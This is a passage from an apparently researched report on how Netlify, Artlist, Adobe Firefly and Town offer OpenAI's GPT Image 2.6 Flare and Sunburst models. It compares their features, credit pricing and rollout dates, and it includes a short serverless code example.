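A simple function might look like this:

```
import OpenAI from "openai";

const openai = new OpenAI();

export default async () => {
  const result = await openai.images.generate({
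    model: "gpt-image-2.6-flare",
    prompt: "A red enamel kettle on an oak table in morning light"
  });
  const picture = Buffer.from(result.data[0].b64_json, "base64");
  return new Response(picture, {
    headers: { "Content-Type": "image/png" }
  });
};
```

The first line loads OpenAI's SDK, a library of ready-made code for using the API. The code contains no key. The developer can switch to Sunburst by changing the model name.

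Netlify doesn't explain billing in the notice. The shop doesn't use its own OpenAI key, so Netlify presumably pays OpenAI and charges the shop. The shop should check Netlify's rates before it uses OpenAI's token prices to budget.

The gateway protects the key, but strangers could still run up the shop's bill by pressing the button. At OpenAI's price of 5.3 cents a picture, a script that pressed it 10,000 times would cost the shop $530. Netlify lists rate limiting, which caps the number of requests, among the features developers get with the models. The shop should check that a suitable limit is in place before opening the page to the public.

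Both models also work in three special kinds of function. A Scheduled Function runs at set times, so it could make a new banner every Monday. A Background Function suits slow jobs, such as a complex picture that takes two minutes. An Edge Function runs on a computer near the visitor, which usually saves only a fraction of a second and would hardly matter when the picture takes at least six seconds.

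Netlify doesn't mention markup, SVGs, GIFs or the complexity setting. Developers use OpenAI's own SDK, so many of the new options may work unchanged. GIFs are less certain to work because OpenAI requires preview access for them, and Netlify's account may be the one that needs it.

### Artlist

Artlist sells music, footage and AI tools to people who make videos. Its help page has the most detailed description we found of another company's product using the 2.6 models. By November 8, four days after the release, Artlist (2026) offered still pictures, edits, GIFs and SVGs. Users choose between Flare and Sunburst, which cost the same.

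Artlist leaves out some of what the API can do:

| | OpenAI's API | Artlist |
|---|---|---|
| Quality settings | `low` to `max` | Low, Medium and High |
| Complexity setting | High by default | Medium by default, under the name "Reasoning" |
| Choosing an area to edit | Mask, markup or prompt | Prompt only |
| Transparent background | Available, including for SVGs | Not available with 2.6 |
| Frames in a GIF | 2 to 16 | 2 to 12 |
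| Starting point for a GIF | A prompt or an existing picture | A prompt only |

Someone who tries Sunburst only in Artlist could easily mistake Artlist's limits for the model's. For example, the kettle shop's SVG logo would come with a solid background, which would show as a box on the side of a red van until a designer deleted it. Artlist recommends the 2.5 models for cutouts.

GIFs in Artlist can be up to 400 pixels wide, which is enough for a sticker or a small character in an app. The rattling lid would look blurry if the shop stretched it across its home page.

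Artlist sells the models, so it has an interest in praising them. It describes their lettering as "near-perfect", while OpenAI still warns about unclear or misplaced text. Artlist also warns that detailed scenes come out simplified as SVGs and can take several minutes. These warnings are more believable than its praise because they could reduce its sales.

### What Artlist charges

Artlist charges in credits. These are its prices for a picture at 1K, the smallest of its three sizes:

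| Quality | New picture, 2.6 | Edit, 2.6 | New picture or edit, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Medium | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| High | 100 | 120 | 100 |

A low-quality edit costs 75% more with 2.6 than with 2.5, even though OpenAI's token prices are the same for both. For a simple change of wall color, the shop might therefore stay with 2.5. But at 2K, the middle size, a high-quality edit costs less with 2.6, at 120 credits instead of 140.

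Drafting at low quality saves much less in Artlist than in the API. A high-quality picture from 2.6 costs twice as much as a low-quality one in Artlist, whereas at OpenAI's prices for GPT Image 2 it costs 35 times as much. Ten low-quality drafts and a high-quality final version cost 600 credits, while ten high-quality pictures cost 1,000.

Artlist suggests trying ideas with Flare at medium quality, then rerunning the best one with Sunburst at high quality. With ten drafts, this costs 1,000 credits, the same as making ten high-quality pictures, so the shop would save time but no credits.

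GIFs are expensive because Artlist charges as much for each frame as for a 1K picture, even though the frame is much smaller. A nine-frame animation costs 450 credits at low quality and 810 at medium. OpenAI's own charge may rise with the number of frames, or Artlist may have chosen a pricing rule that is easy to explain.

Artlist also lists prices for editing GIFs, but describes GIFs as "prompt-only" on the same page. Anyone who wants to animate an existing photo should check whether the app allows it before buying credits.

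Artlist charges the same for an SVG as for a new 1K picture of the same quality. OpenAI bills for two models when it makes an SVG, so either Artlist earns less on each SVG or the second model adds little to the cost.

Artlist's Unlimited plans cover some uses of the original GPT Image 2 but not the 2.5 or 2.6 models, so a subscriber who switches to Flare for everyday pictures may have to spend credits on work that the plan covered before.

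### Adobe Firefly

Adobe Firefly is a set of AI tools for making and editing pictures and video. *Firefly's Creative Agent*, an article published by The Design Tools on November 24, 2026, lists GPT Image 2.6 among Firefly's models. It presents Firefly as a way to use models from many companies, including the video model Kling, through one Adobe subscription.

This is weaker evidence than a notice from Adobe. The article appeared 20 days after OpenAI's release, but it doesn't establish when Adobe added the model. The name "GPT Image 2.6" could also refer to Flare, Sunburst or both.

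### Town

OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Town, a San Francisco startup with an AI office assistant, had explored animated characters with the API.

Animated characters would fit Town's product because it already represents its assistants with illustrated characters, including a gray robot and a green dragon. *Town raises $108M at $1B valuation for AI assistants that team up* (Dina, 2026) reports that each worker gets an assistant called a Townie, which connects to their email, documents and calendar. Townies can also ask each other questions and hand off work.

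Generating a GIF can take more than a minute, so Town would need to make in advance the character that customers see while they wait for a reply. Once Town has a good loop, such as a dragon blinking, it can show the same file to every customer without paying OpenAI for another request.

Town's customers probably wouldn't choose between Flare and Sunburst. Dina reports that Town uses models from the major AI labs and selects one for each task. If Town does the same for artwork, it could replace OpenAI's model with another company's without changing how customers use the product.

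The article about Town appeared on October 19, before OpenAI released the 2.6 models, so it can't show whether Town's customers have the animations. OpenAI's word "explored" could describe a finished feature or a trial. Town probably had early access, since OpenAI mentioned its work on release day and the 2.5 models couldn't make GIFs.

### Availability and use

The products differ in how quickly they offered the models and how much of 2.6 they are known to include:

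| Product | When it had the models | Days after release | Who chooses Flare or Sunburst | Confirmed 2.6 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netlify AI Gateway | November 4 | 0 | The developer | None listed |
| Artlist | By November 8 | 4 at most | The user | Complexity, GIFs and SVGs |
| Linearity | November 14, unconfirmed | 10 | Unknown | None |
| Adobe Firefly | By November 24 | 20 at most | Unknown | None |
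| Town | Probably before release | Not applicable | Probably Town | GIFs, perhaps only in a trial |

Netlify adopted the models fastest, but it had the least to build because its gateway mainly had to accept two new model names. A design app needs buttons, prices and instructions for every feature it adds. Artlist did much more of that work than Netlify within four days.

These dates show when the models became available but don't measure how many people used them. Netlify could have offered Flare on release day without any customer requesting an image, and Artlist doesn't say how many people have chosen 2.6 over the other models it sells.

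OpenAI's customer examples have a different weakness, because OpenAI chose which companies to feature. It had much more reason to pick Town's characters and OpenArt's cartoon office worker than a company that tried Sunburst and went back to an older model. These customers' praise can show what the models do well in a favorable case, but not how often other companies get the same results.
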